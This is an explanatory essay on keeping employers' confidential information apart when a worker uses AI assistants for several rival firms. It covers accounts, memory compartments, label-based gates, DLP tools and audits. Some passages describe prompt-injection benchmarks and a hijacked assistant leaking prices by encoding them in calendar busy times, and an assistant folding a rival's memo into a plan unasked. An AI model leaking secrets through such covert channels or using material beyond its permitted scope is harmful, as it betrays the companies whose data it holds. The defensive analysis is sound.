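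That evidence can be hard to get. When Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI over engineers who had left, the court permanently dismissed the case and refused to let xAI use the lawsuit to look for the evidence it lacked, according to IPWatchdog's *When Trade Secret Claims Become Non-Competes by Another Name* (2026).

The main reason for rejecting the doctrine is that it can cost people their livelihoods, which mostly doesn't apply to an assistant. Redmond could not leave his knowledge at PepsiCo, so the court could prevent its use only by keeping him out of the job. An assistant has no livelihood to lose, and it can do Alder's work in a new session that has never received Birch's memo. Proof is also easier. As long as the model and the records are still available, a tester can run the assistant on the same work with and without the memo, whereas nobody could rerun Redmond's first year at Quaker without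 PepsiCo's plans in his head.

The objection becomes strong again if restricting the assistant also restricts Dana. Suppose Birch's contract barred her from using any assistant at Alder because she had once used one at Birch. Colleagues who still had assistants might finish their work much faster, and she could lose the job. A court or employer should therefore restrict the stored information, which Dana doesn't need for her work at Alder. Even then, she would remember the price cut and could influence Alder's plan, as Redmond might have influenced Quaker's. A new session also wouldn't undo any training on the memo.

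### Would a ban on influence also ban learning?

A strict ban would stop the assistant from reusing a forecasting method it first saw at Birch, or from remembering that Dana likes short reports. The assistant could not move an Alder meeting that clashed with one at Birch. *GIF* (2026) raises a more technical version of this objection. In a language model, any piece of text may slightly affect every later piece, so a rule of zero influence would either block far too much or be impossible to check in practice.

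One reply is to make exceptions explicit. *AgentSecBench* (2026) notes that later work on noninterference allows information flows that a policy expressly permits. In the pricing test, the tester would include the forecasting method and Dana's free times in both sets of runs and vary only the price cut and other confidential material. The method could then influence Alder's plan to any degree without affecting the result. This allows the assistant to learn, but somebody has to decide what to permit, and Birch and Dana may disagree.

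*GIF* proposes measuring how strongly a passage affects the output and intervening only when the effect is large enough. That seems reasonable for a habit such as writing short reports. It is riskier for prices, because small influences can add up over many plans, as they did for the guesser who averaged 25 plans. A large change in wording may also be harmless, while changing "April" to "March" could wipe out Birch's advantage. For the price cut, keeping the memo out of Alder's session is safer than setting an acceptable amount of influence.

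Lessons from experience are harder to classify. Suppose the assistant learned from Birch's past results that early discounts win back lost customers, and it now recommends one to Alder. Comparing runs with and without those results could show that the advice came from them. But these comparisons can't show whether the lesson is general knowledge in the trade or a finding that Birch paid for and kept secret, which determines whether Birch can object.

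## How should accounts, memory and tools be divided?

Birch's memo can't influence Alder's plan if the memo never enters the session in which the assistant writes the plan. Developers can arrange this in several ways, which differ mainly in how they handle work that involves more than one employer. Suppose Dana also wants an hour on Thursday when she is free at all three jobs. An assistant that can see only one employer's calendar can't find that hour.

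| Design | Alder's pricing plan | A free hour in three calendars | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate assistant for each employer | Alder's assistant never has Birch's files | Dana compares the calendars herself | Whatever Dana types or pastes, and connectors to the wrong mailbox |
| One assistant with a sealed compartment for each employer | The same, if the provider's software keeps the compartments apart | Dana opens each compartment in turn | Work done in the wrong compartment, and anything the compartments share |
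| One shared store with labels that software enforces | The software withholds the memo or blocks the draft | Works if an approved filter first turns entries into "busy" | Documents with wrong labels |
| Separate assistants plus a small coordinator | The same as with separate assistants | The coordinator compares busy times | Whatever Dana types, and what the busy times reveal |

### A separate assistant for each employer

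Dana could open a separate ChatGPT account for each job. According to OpenAI's *Using multiple ChatGPT accounts on web and mobile*, each account keeps its own chats, files, memory and settings, and switching accounts doesn't share them. So nothing stored in the Birch account can enter the context window while she works in the Alder account.

The drawbacks of separate accounts are mostly small and daily. ChatGPT keeps at most two accounts signed in, so Dana has to log out of one to reach the third. She will be tempted to do Cedar's work in whichever account is open. On a phone, tapping a notification from the other account switches to that account, where she might start typing about the wrong employer. Each paid account also needs its own subscription, and each assistant has to learn separately that she likes short reports.

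If Birch provides the account, Birch's controls apply to the data she creates there, according to OpenAI's guidance on managed accounts. OpenAI doesn't train its models on business workspaces' data by default, while a setting determines whether it trains on data from personal plans, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. That difference could matter if Birch has to show that it protected its trade secrets.

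Merging workspaces can undo the separation. A person who accepts an invitation to a ChatGPT Business workspace can choose to merge her personal workspace into it. OpenAI warns that this moves all her conversations and memories, that ChatGPT keeps using them there, and that she can't reverse it. If Dana had used her personal account for Alder and merged it when she joined Birch's workspace, Alder's sales figures would be in the memory of the assistant she uses for Birch. Birch's administrators wouldn't automatically be able to read her private conversations, but the assistant could draw on them.

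Separate accounts also don't prevent Dana from connecting Birch's mailbox to her Alder account. A training guide from OpenAI, Stegall (2026), in *Get started with ChatGPT Work*, tells users not to connect company email, calendars or files to a personal account unless their organisation permits it. Employers can enforce part of this themselves. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes two settings that work from opposite sides:

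- Birch, if it has an Enterprise plan, can ask OpenAI to stop anyone with a Birch email address from connecting that account to an outside ChatGPT workspace. The block covers 29 listed apps, including Gmail, Outlook and SharePoint. It applies only to new connections, so a mailbox that Dana connected last spring stays connected.
- Alder can list the email domains whose accounts its staff may connect to an app in its own workspace. With only Alder's domain on the list, Birch's mailbox can't get in. If Alder leaves the list empty, every domain can.

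Each company can use these settings without the other's cooperation, and without even knowing who the other is. That makes them more useful to competitors than a control the two would have to run together.

In August 2026 Microsoft began merging its personal and work Copilot apps into one app that holds both kinds of account. Office Watch's *Two Copilot Apps Become One* (2026) warns that this makes it much easier to paste company material into a personal chat by mistake.

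Inside Word, Outlook and similar programs, one account's Copilot licence can work on files that belong to another account. According to Microsoft's guidance for administrators, data protection always follows the identity that opened the file. If Dana opens a Birch document with her Birch login while her licence comes from elsewhere, Birch's protections still apply. Copilot can't search Birch's mail and files as a whole or answer questions about documents other than the open one. But it can write a draft from specific documents that Dana names, if the active account has access to them. Copilot is therefore much less likely to find the memo by accident, but these limits don't stop Dana from directing Copilot to it.

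Microsoft's documentation doesn't make clear whether a licence from Alder works on Birch's files. The guidance for administrators allows a licence "from outside your organization", which seems to include Alder's. The help page for users is narrower. It says a work licence covers files owned by the organisation that supplied it and by "other Microsoft accounts", a term it otherwise uses for personal accounts. Birch can avoid the question by turning off the use of outside licences on its documents. It has to do this itself, because Microsoft allows outside licences by default, except on a few government or China-based services.

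### Compartments inside one assistant

A single assistant could keep a sealed compartment for each employer, with its own memory, files and connectors. ChatGPT workspaces come close to this. If Dana declines to merge her personal workspace into the Business workspace, their conversations and memories stay separate. The pricing plan is then as safe as it would be with separate assistants, as long as the provider's software has no faults and Dana picks the right compartment. But anyone who steals her assistant password may get all three employers' material at once.

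Some users want less separation. In *Combining knowledge from separate accounts*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, someone asks for a single subscription and a single memory across a personal and a team workspace, and says this situation is common for founders and small business owners. A founder who owns all the information is free to combine it, but Dana isn't, although she would find a single memory just as convenient.

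Memory and connectors have to be in the same compartment because information moves both ways between them. ChatGPT can turn what it reads in a connected app into a memory, although some sources block this. It may also share relevant memories with apps it uses. A memory from Birch could therefore reach Alder's pricing software directly, before anyone has written a plan. For people with several accounts connected to one app, OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* suggests naming the right account in the request if the app uses the wrong one. That corrects a mistake someone has noticed, but it doesn't keep the accounts apart.

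OpenAI's dots separate jobs even less. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* presents them as assistants for both home and work. A dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory, according to *Getting started with your dot*, and works across whichever apps its user connects. In *OpenAI's Dots*, a review from launch week, Voorhees (2026) complained that users could have only one dot and so couldn't separate work from personal tasks. OpenAI told him it planned to allow more. Members of an employer's workspace can each create one dot there, so Dana could apparently have one at Birch and another at Alder if both companies use ChatGPT.

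If Dana uses one personal dot for everything, the separation depends on which apps she connects, what she permits and what rules she writes. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts. A check on outgoing messages could stop the plan from going to the wrong person, but it would come too late to keep Birch's memo from influencing the draft. Dots also act without being asked. In *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, a blog post from a rival vendor, Reynar (2026) relates OpenAI's example of a tester whose dot noticed a missing invoice, prepared it, and sent it once he approved. Similarly, a dot might use Birch's memo to improve Alder's plan before Dana asks it to.

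### Do headings in memory help?

A compartment protects Birch only if its contents stay out of the context window. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a much weaker form of separation. They gave seven models the same stored memories in every case but sorted them under headings such as health, finance and employment. They then used PersistBench to measure how often a memory from one part of a user's life wrongly affected an answer about another.

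With a plain list, this happened in 56.2% of tests on average. Letting a model add its own headings to a fixed set of eleven lowered the rate by about nine percentage points, and all the models improved. DeepSeek V3.2's rate fell from 69% to 55%. The models also became slightly better at using relevant memories. The fixed headings alone lowered the rate by about six points, and dividing them into subheadings lowered it by about four.

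A filter that left out memories with little similarity to the request cut the average rate much further, to 24.4%. But in tests where a memory would have helped, the models then failed to use it 71.3% of the time, up from 23.3%. Like other relevance filters, this one would probably also let through Birch's price cut.

Partitioned memory alone therefore reduces misuse a little. It would probably help Birch less than these averages suggest, because the headings divide memories by subject, so Alder's sales figures and Birch's price cut could both go under "employment". Hannoon and colleagues found that sorting works best when memories clearly belong to one category, and they tested at most 16 memories per request. Dana's memories would need to be sorted by employer, and the software would need to leave out the other employers' compartments entirely.

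### A gate in front of the documents

With a shared store, all three employers' documents stay in one place and software decides which of them the model may have. Privacy Conductor, the clinic system that Thornton and colleagues built, does this with a gate between the model and the documents:

1. A search component proposes documents that might answer the request, and passes on only their identifiers.
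2. The gate compares each document's label with the role in which the person is working and the list of patients assigned to her. It reads neither the document nor the wording of the request.
3. The software fetches only the documents that pass, and puts them in the model's context window.

Thornton and colleagues point out that if software ranks documents by content before it checks permission, the ranking itself can reveal information. Suppose a search for "battery pricing next year" returns Alder's files in second to fifth place. The missing first result suggests that somebody else has a very relevant document.

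The gate's decision doesn't depend on how a request is worded, so Dana can't get past it by asking for "the best plan you can make from everything you have". If she is working as Dana at Alder, the memo stays out. The gate made the correct decision in all 2,520 test cases, as expected, because it applies fixed rules to labels that define the right answer. But it only controls what the model receives and has no effect on a memo that entered the conversation earlier, so Dana still needs a new session when she changes employers.

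The labels are the weak point, because language models often got the lists of permitted recipients wrong. Thornton and colleagues found that larger models, more reasoning and majority votes didn't fix this. They also tested the models on 214 information flows from court cases under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. The most accurate configuration got 87.8% right overall but allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibited. The overall score looks good only because the prohibited disclosures, which a gate is meant to stop, were rare in the test.

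Dana's case needs less judgement than a clinic's. Software can label everything from Birch's tenant "Birch" without reading it, and will usually be right unless somebody has sent a document to the wrong place. Deciding what may leave Birch requires judgement, so a person at Birch should make those exceptions.

Some products already act on labels people have applied. ChatGPT Enterprise administrators can exclude Outlook messages with chosen sensitivity labels, but OpenAI notes that the setting doesn't check labels inside attachments. If someone at Birch attaches the confidential memo to an unlabelled email, the setting won't exclude it. If the email does have the label, the setting keeps it from ChatGPT even when Dana is doing Birch's own work.

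### Planning before reading

A gate controls what the model may read. Other systems also track the information through the rest of the task. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) has the model write a complete plan before it sees any data. For Dana's request, the plan might be to read Alder's sales figures, draft prices from them, and save the result in Alder's folder. Software then traces the labels through every step of the plan. If the plan also included Birch's memo, the software would reject it before opening any files, because information labelled "Birch" would end up in Alder's folder.

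Once a plan passes, an ordinary program carries it out and can't add, remove or reorder steps. A second model may process the documents' text but can't change the plan. The system stores results with their labels, and in later sessions the planning model sees only a description of each. Each description needs careful wording because it could itself reveal the secret, as "Birch memo on the March price cut" would.

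Girrens and Wang tested the system with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that an assistant reads. No attacks succeeded in the original benchmark, and 0.2% succeeded in an extended version where an attack could be stored and take effect during a later request. But the label checks reduced the share of tasks completed by more than two-fifths, from 53.0% to 29.0% in the original benchmark and from 62.5% to 35.3% in the extended one.

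Most of that loss came from checks on whether data was trustworthy rather than confidential. For example, those checks stop an assistant from paying an account number found in an emailed invoice, even when the invoice is real. Dana mainly needs the confidentiality checks, which might cause a smaller loss. She would still have to accept plans that the model makes without seeing the data. A plan can contain branches, such as "if sales fell, consider a discount", but only those the model included beforehand. SPA also does not let the model revise a rejected plan, since it could otherwise keep trying until one passed.

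### Recovering from a blocked action

Refusing is safe, but it leaves Dana's plan unfinished. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for a permitted way to continue. Each label includes a list of the people who may read the information. As under Liu's audience rule, when sources are combined, only people allowed to read every source may read the result, so a draft based on Alder's sales figures and Birch's memo may go to Dana alone. Reading more documents can't help, because a new source can remove readers but never add them.

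Before allowing an action, APPA works out what the label would become, so it catches tools that read and send in one step. In one of the tests, a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. Software that checked only the label from before the call would allow this, because the assistant had not yet read anything confidential. APPA also checks what a tool returns before the model sees it, in case the tool does something its description didn't mention.

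If APPA blocks an action, it searches for steps that would make the action acceptable. The assistant may need to complete a required step it skipped, such as a legal review. An approved program may be able to remove the confidential part, or someone with authority may allow this one action. The assistant can also read risky material in a temporary branch, a copy of the session that takes on the stricter label. The branch returns an answer from a fixed list, and the main session keeps its old label.

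Kravchenko and colleagues ran 6,600 test episodes. With APPA, the assistant completed between 64.2% and 91% of its tasks, depending on the test, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected episodes. If the episodes were independent, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 0.2%. The completion rates aren't directly comparable with SPA's because the tasks were different, but they suggest that a way to recover can preserve much of the usefulness that strict labels remove.

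Like SPA's results, these results concern attackers, not a user with two rival employers. Both systems could stop the assistant from accidentally copying Birch's memo into Alder's folder, but neither could stop Dana from typing in what she remembers.

### A coordinator for the calendar

The shared store handles the pricing plan but has trouble with the free hour, because reading all three calendars gives the session a label that nobody but Dana satisfies. A small coordinator avoids this by never reading them. Each employer's assistant stays separate, and the coordinator can ask it only a few kinds of question:

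1. Dana asks the coordinator for a free hour on Thursday between 9 and 5.
2. It asks each assistant which of those eight hours are taken.
3. Each assistant reads its own calendar and returns a list of hours. Software rejects anything else, including a meeting's title.
4. Alder's assistant reports 9 to 11 and 2 to 3, Birch's reports 11 to 12 and 2 to 4, and Cedar's reports 1 to 2. The coordinator tells Dana that she is free at noon and at 4, and then deletes the lists.

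The coordinator rightly contributes nothing to the pricing plan. Letting it ask Birch's assistant "Is there anything I should know about spring prices?" would recreate the original leak.

APPA's temporary branches return answers in much the same way, but each branch starts with a copy of everything in the main session. If Dana opened a branch from Alder's session to read Birch's calendar, the branch would hold material from both companies, even though it returned only "busy". With separate assistants, no context window ever holds both companies' material.

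Even busy times reveal a little. Ten hours, each marked busy or free, are enough to encode any whole-dollar price up to $1,023, so an attacker who had taken over the assistant could in principle use a 40-hour week to leak four prices. Asking about one hour at a time, and stopping at the first that suits all three employers, would reveal much less. The more ordinary risk is that a colleague at Alder sees Dana's whole week blocked out just before Birch changes its prices. Dana should therefore pass on only the hour she has chosen.

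The main drawback is that somebody has to define every kind of question in advance. A coordinator that receives only free hours can't help Alder apply for a loan from Cedar, because the application requires real sales figures. But few of Dana's tasks need information from two employers, and scheduling is probably the most frequent. For two direct competitors, separate assistants with a coordinator handle both test tasks while relying least on labels and on the model's judgement. Dana may be able to build a simple version now, if her employers allow it, by sharing only the free and busy times from each work calendar with her personal calendar.

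### Who may approve a release?

Tasks like the loan application need an approved release. APPA gives each person or program that can approve releases a written mandate stating what information they may approve for release and to whom. Birch's finance director might have a mandate to release old forecasting templates but not unannounced prices. When information belongs to two companies, the system can require approval from both. Dana can't give Birch's approval by typing "yes" in the chat, because APPA doesn't let users override the policy that way.

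Kravchenko and colleagues also let a fixed rule or a second language model give approval. A rule suits simple cases, such as always permitting the word "busy". A model is a poor choice for protecting Birch's secrets, because the models allowed many prohibited disclosures in the HIPAA cases.

An approval in APPA covers one exact action, including its full content and recipient. It doesn't loosen the session's label, and nobody can reuse it. If the finance director lets Dana send a template to Alder on Monday, the assistant can't send a revised version on Tuesday without asking again. This is stricter than an "allow" setting that stays on for months, and it leaves a record of what the director agreed to.

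### What a request can reveal

Exact approval creates a problem when the two companies are rivals, because Birch's finance director has to see what she is approving. If the assistant has already put Birch's template into Alder's pricing plan, she would have to read the plan, and Birch would learn Alder's prices.

Dana can avoid this by asking for the template alone, before it enters any Alder document. Birch's assistant makes a copy without the regional weights, and the director checks it. The copy then goes to Alder as a finished file, and nobody at Birch sees what Alder does with it.

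The reason given for the request can also reveal confidential information. "For Alder's spring pricing plan" would tell Birch what Alder is working on. But Birch needs to know that the template is going to a competitor so that it can judge the risk. "For use at Alder" is probably enough, since Birch should already know about Dana's other job. If Birch approves blank templates in general, before anyone needs one, it learns nothing about Alder's timing.

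Refusals can also reveal confidential information. When Privacy Conductor blocks a document, it can either withhold the document silently or give the model a reason. In Alder's session it should withhold documents silently, because a message such as "Birch pricing memo withheld" would reveal in the context window that the memo exists. However, Dana may then not realise that the assistant is missing something she was entitled to use.

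### Why people stop reading the prompts

If every movement of information required approval, Dana would soon approve requests without reading them. Kravchenko and colleagues call this approval fatigue and list it, along with lost usefulness, among the drawbacks of mandatory human approval. Suppose the assistant asks her 40 times a day, 250 days a year, and one request in 1,000 would leak something. She would see 10,000 requests a year, 10 of them dangerous, and reading them all for 20 seconds each would take about 56 hours. She would also learn that "approve" is almost always the right answer, so she would have little reason to look closely at the dangerous ones.

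Voorhees wrote that his dot's early requests for access felt natural and made him comfortable with letting it do more. That is good design for winning a user's trust, but it also means a person may grant the assistant broad access in the first week, when she has seen few of its mistakes.

If the assistant asks for permission less often, it may ask at the wrong moment. ChatGPT has a setting that lets it read from connected apps without asking but makes it ask before changing anything. Dana would get no prompt when the assistant read Birch's memo, only when it saved Alder's plan. By then, the plan might show no sign of the memo. The strictest setting also makes the assistant ask before reading, which would produce far more prompts.

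Software should therefore settle the clear cases without asking anyone. It can always let "busy" through and block Birch's unannounced prices from Alder. Each remaining request should go to the company that owns the information and show the exact content, its source and who will receive it. A finance director who gets two such requests a month has time to read them.

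## What can each employer detect or check?

Birch's finance director can refuse a release only if somebody asks for one. If the assistant uses the price cut without asking, Birch has to find out some other way. Companies commonly rely on data-loss prevention (DLP) software, which inspects data leaving an organisation and warns about or blocks what looks confidential.

In Purview, Microsoft's version, an administrator writes rules that set what to look for, where to look and what to do about a match. The responses Microsoft lists include warning the user, blocking the action unless she types a reason for going ahead, and blocking it outright. A company can first run a rule in simulation mode, which records matches without blocking anything.

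### Five ways to recognise a secret

Suppose Birch's memo contains the sentence "From 12 March the B-2140 battery will cost $399, down from $450". The simplest way to protect it is a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", which a person or program attaches to the whole file. Microsoft stores the label as plain text in the file's metadata, so the label stays with the file wherever anyone saves it.

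Pattern matching searches the text instead. It works well for payment card numbers, which have a standard format and a built-in check digit, and it can also require a related word nearby. Prices appear in many harmless documents, so Birch would do better to search for "Heron", its code name for the price cut.

Exact data matching searches for the real values a company wants to protect, which the company lists in a table. According to Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types*, the table can hold up to 100 million rows. The company converts each value into a hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input, and uploads only the hashes. The main value must follow a pattern the software can already recognise, and supporting values must appear close to it. If Birch has defined a pattern for its product codes, it could use B-2140 as the main value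 and $399 as a supporting one.

A document fingerprint is a hash of the pattern of words in a document. Exact matching misses any copy with even a small change, so administrators can choose partial matching and require 30% to 90% of the text to match. Microsoft designed fingerprints mainly for standard forms, but it also recommends them for a small number of very sensitive documents. The original must have at least 256 characters, so Birch could fingerprint the memo but not the sentence about the B-2140.

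A classifier trained on hundreds of examples can recognise a kind of document, whatever its wording. Microsoft's *Learn about trainable classifiers* suggests that a company might train one to recognise pricing information. Classifiers can't read encrypted files.

### Following the price cut to Alder

Suppose Birch's software could inspect Alder's finished plan, which is the most favorable case for these methods. The assistant might copy the sentence from the memo, paraphrase it as "expected discounting by a competitor", or recommend an early discount without mentioning Birch.

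| Check | Copied word for word | Paraphrased | Used without being mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity label | Works if the labelled file itself is attached; pasted text can lose the label | Works only if the assistant labels its draft to match its sources | Works only if the assistant labels its draft to match its sources |
| Pattern or keyword | Works if the copied text includes "Heron" | Misses it | Misses it |
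| Exact data matching | Works if both B-2140 and $399 are in the table | Misses it | Misses it |
| Document fingerprint | Works if the plan reproduces enough of the memo, but one sentence is too little | Misses it | Misses it |
| Trained classifier | Flags a pricing document | Flags a pricing document | Flags a pricing document |

The classifier seems to do best, but it would also flag a plan that Alder's staff had written without help from Birch, because Alder's plan is supposed to be about prices. Showing that the memo had influenced the third version would require the repeated runs described earlier.

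Labels could cover all three versions if the assistant passed them on. Microsoft says that when Copilot writes something from labelled files, the new document automatically gets the highest-priority label among its sources. This is a commercial form of the labels that only rise, and it doesn't depend on how the assistant words the draft. It falls short in Dana's case because Microsoft ranks labels by priority, while Birch needs to know whose secrets a draft contains. If Alder and Birch both used "Confidential" as their top label, a plan based on both companies' files would be labelled "Confidential", like any other sensitive document at Alder.

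What an employer can detect depends as much on where it checks as on how. Software on a laptop can stop staff from copying a file to a USB drive. Microsoft Purview can inspect what staff send through the company's network or browser to outside services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. It can also check mail and shared files in Microsoft's cloud services.

A connector avoids most of these checkpoints. The memo goes from Birch's cloud mailbox to the assistant provider's servers without passing through Dana's laptop or Birch's office network. Purview scans new messages in the mailbox but not old ones, so an assistant that reads last month's memo may not set off an alert there either. The finished plan then goes to Alder's shared folder, where only Alder's rules apply.

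### Nine leaks in 109 alerts

Even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false alarms if real leaks are rare. Suppose a company sends 10,000 messages a day and ten of them leak something. The software detects 90% of the leaks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages:

- Real leaks flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- Harmless messages flagged: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- Total alerts: about 109

Only about one alert in 12 is a real leak, and the software still misses one leak a day. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the company needs about nine hours of staff time a day. Microsoft warns that too many false alarms make it more likely that staff will miss a real leak.

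Raising detection to 99% would hardly help, because only ten of about 110 alerts would be real leaks. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% instead would leave 19 alerts, nearly half of them real. But the usual ways to do this also miss small leaks. For cases where small amounts of sensitive data don't matter, Microsoft suggests requiring more matches in a document before the software raises an alert. That suits a company worried about lists of card numbers, but a single sentence is enough to reveal Birch's price cut.

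The assumption of 90% detection may also be generous. An older version of Forcepoint's DLP software rejected a newly trained classifier only if its recall, the share of real cases it finds, fell below 70%. The assumed ten leaks a day is also high. With one leak a day, only about one alert in 112 would be real.

A few narrow rules would help Birch more than one general rule about confidential business information. A search for "Heron" in messages to outside addresses might produce a handful of alerts a month, few enough that someone could read them all. But it would miss every paraphrase that leaves out the code name.

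### Controls on the AI tools themselves

Employers can also restrict what an assistant may read. With Purview, an administrator can stop Copilot from using files and emails with chosen labels. According to Microsoft, Copilot then leaves their contents out of its answer but may still cite them. If Birch named a file "March price cut", the citation alone would give away the secret. Purview also checks text that a user types into a prompt, but not the contents of files uploaded with it. In October, *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) still warned administrators about both gaps.

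Microsoft has been closing some other gaps. The label rule originally covered only files stored in SharePoint and OneDrive. itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* reproduces a Microsoft notice extending it to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files stored anywhere, including on a laptop, by the end of June 2026. Unlabelled files are harder to protect. Microsoft plans a control that would keep sensitive files and emails out of its Cowork agent's answers even without a label, and expects to release it in January 2027, according to Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026).

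On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot Chat was using emails labelled confidential, although their label rules prohibited it. In an advisory of 3 February, quoted in Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft blamed a "code issue" affecting messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared to be unaffected. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February and expected to finish by the 24th.

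Microsoft confirmed the fault in a statement that appears in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. It said nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That may well be true, but it wouldn't reassure Birch much, because Dana is authorised to read the memo too.

A company can test such a rule with a harmless secret. After the fix, Office 365 IT Pros sent a labelled email about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot withheld the contents but said it had found an internal reference it couldn't disclose. The rule worked as designed, but the answer revealed that a confidential email about the project existed.

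### Which accounts and connectors may Dana use?

If Alder gives Dana a laptop, it can limit which accounts she uses on it. Microsoft's *Set up tenant restrictions v2* explains how a company can block sign-ins to other organisations' tenants and to personal Microsoft accounts from its own devices and networks, with exceptions for chosen partners. Alder could stop Dana from opening Birch's mail on that laptop, which would remove one way for the two companies' files to mix.

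Claude has a similar restriction for companies on its Enterprise plan. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes how it works:

1. Dana opens Claude on Alder's network.
2. Alder's proxy, a relay that her traffic passes through, decrypts the request and adds a list of approved organisations.
3. Anthropic compares her account with the list and refuses the request if its organisation isn't there.

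*Configure Custom Headers* (2026), from Microsoft's documentation, gives the equivalent setting for ChatGPT workspaces. These blocks are hard to get around in Alder's office but don't work on Dana's own laptop at home, because no proxy there adds the list. A part-time contractor with three clients may well do most of her work on her own laptop.

Birch has some control over connectors even then, because it owns the mailbox they connect to. For some functions, ChatGPT's Outlook, Teams and SharePoint connectors need permissions that only an administrator of Birch's Microsoft tenant can grant. OpenAI says these permissions cover its application across the whole tenant. If Birch grants them for its own ChatGPT workspace, it probably can't rely on them alone to stop Dana from connecting the same mailbox to a personal account. It would also need the separate restriction on company email addresses,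 and would have to find and remove any older connections.

Birch can also turn individual actions on or off in its own workspace. For example, it could let ChatGPT read a file store but not write to it, and block new actions until someone has reviewed them. On Enterprise plans, it can exclude whole SharePoint sites or shared Google drives. OpenAI advises administrators to test one permitted and one restricted item after changing these settings, which is sensible given the Copilot fault.

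All these controls work best against accidents. Microsoft's *Data loss prevention overview* says that a user determined to send data out will find another way. Dana, for example, could photograph the memo with her phone.

### Alder can't look without seeing Birch's secrets

A company can inspect everything on its systems if they hold only its own staff's work and its own secrets. But if Dana runs her assistant in a personal cloud account, no employer has a right to open the account, and any employer that did would also see the others' confidential information. For example, Alder might suspect that its new pricing plan contains somebody else's information and ask for the assistant's full history. That history includes Birch's memo, so the check would itself reveal the memo to Alder.

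Ordinary monitoring can cause the same problem. When Purview finds a match, investigators can view the text around it. If Dana answers a Birch email on Alder's laptop and the software flags it, Alder's security staff may read part of the email. Adding Birch's organisation to Alder's approved list for Claude would be riskier still, because Alder's proxy has to decrypt the traffic, so blocking Birch's account on Alder's network protects Birch better than allowing it.

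Birch could give Alder a way to search for the secret without revealing it, such as a table of hashes for exact matching. This wouldn't protect something as simple as a price, because Alder could hash every whole-dollar price up to $1,000 and see which one matched. Microsoft's system mixes random text into each value before hashing it, but that wouldn't prevent the guessing, because Alder would need the same random text to make its own comparisons. Even if Alder couldn't read the table, it would learn that Birch had a secret worth searching for.

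The provider's records are a better starting point. For each session, the provider could log which tenant each document came from and where the assistant sent the result, but not the documents' contents. An entry such as "three items from Alder, one from Birch, result saved to Alder" would be enough to justify an investigation. Birch would need to see only entries involving its own files, with the other company's name removed. But a series of entries could still reveal when Dana was working on something related to Birch's prices, so a monthly total would be safer than a live feed.

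But Birch has no contract with the provider of Dana's personal account and can't demand the records. The records would also miss anything she typed from memory, and they could expire before Birch knows to look. Microsoft keeps DLP alerts for 30 days in one of its dashboards and six months in another. If the assistant leaked the price cut in August and Birch became suspicious in March, the alerts would be gone from both.

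A neutral auditor could examine the full history under a duty of confidence to both companies and report only whether any Birch material had entered an Alder session. The auditor could also repeat the pricing task with and without the memo, which neither company could safely do itself. That would be the most informative check after a suspected leak, but it is probably too expensive for routine use, and it lets another person learn both companies' secrets. Alder and Birch should agree on the auditor before there is a dispute, so that neither investigates itself as KPMG did.

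For routine checks, Birch could ask for proof of the assistant's settings instead of its contents. The provider might issue a signed statement that Dana's personal account has had no connector to Birch's email domain since 1 September. That reveals nothing about Alder. A full list of her connectors would identify her other clients, so Birch should ask only about its own domain. A screenshot from Dana is easier to get, but it shows the settings at one moment, and she could change them later. Neither kind of proof covers pasted text or a second account that Birch doesn't know about.

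Contract terms cost the least, and even the smallest client can use them. Birch's contract could name the assistants Dana may use, forbid connecting its systems to any other, require her to report a suspected leak within a day, and let an agreed auditor examine the records if there is good reason. These terms would support Birch's claim that it took reasonable steps to protect its secrets. But they rely on Dana, and the PwC case shows the risk of relying on signed promises alone.

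The inspection problem largely disappears if each employer supplies its own assistant. Birch can read everything in its own account without seeing anything from Alder, unless Dana puts it there. This is a strong argument for separate accounts, which also keep the memo out of Alder's context window. The employers would need an auditor only when information appears to have crossed from one account to the other.

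### Should Birch simply ban personal assistants?

A ban on using personal assistants for Birch's work has several advantages for a direct competitor of Alder. Birch can explain it to Dana in one sentence. It doesn't have to examine the memory settings of every new product, and it can enforce much of the ban by blocking connections to its mail and files. Unlike the detection methods above, the ban guarantees that, if Dana complies, no personal assistant receives the memo, so none can retrieve it, store it or be influenced by it.

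The main objection to a ban is that people will use the tools anyway and hide it. ITPro reports that almost a third of workers already use AI covertly at work, and cites the security company Netskope on a surge in data policy breaches. The article gives no sample or definition for the figure, and Netskope sells software for controlling this kind of use. The figure also doesn't separate companies that supply a good assistant from companies that supply none, so it can't show whether bans fail. Still, Birch would be unwise to assume that everyone will obey a ban.

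Before Birch blocks outside AI services, it can monitor traffic to them on company devices. This would give it better evidence of how much its own staff use them, though it would miss what Dana does at home. If many people use one service, they probably need something that Birch's own tools don't provide.

A ban can also make a leak worse by discouraging people from admitting it. Suppose Dana breaks the rule, notices Birch's price in Alder's draft and deletes the draft. If she would lose her job for reporting this, she will be tempted to say nothing, and Birch will never learn that its memo is still in her assistant's memory. Birch could promise not to dismiss anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake. This would make the ban a slightly weaker deterrent, but it seems worthwhile because Birch has so few other ways to learn of a leak.

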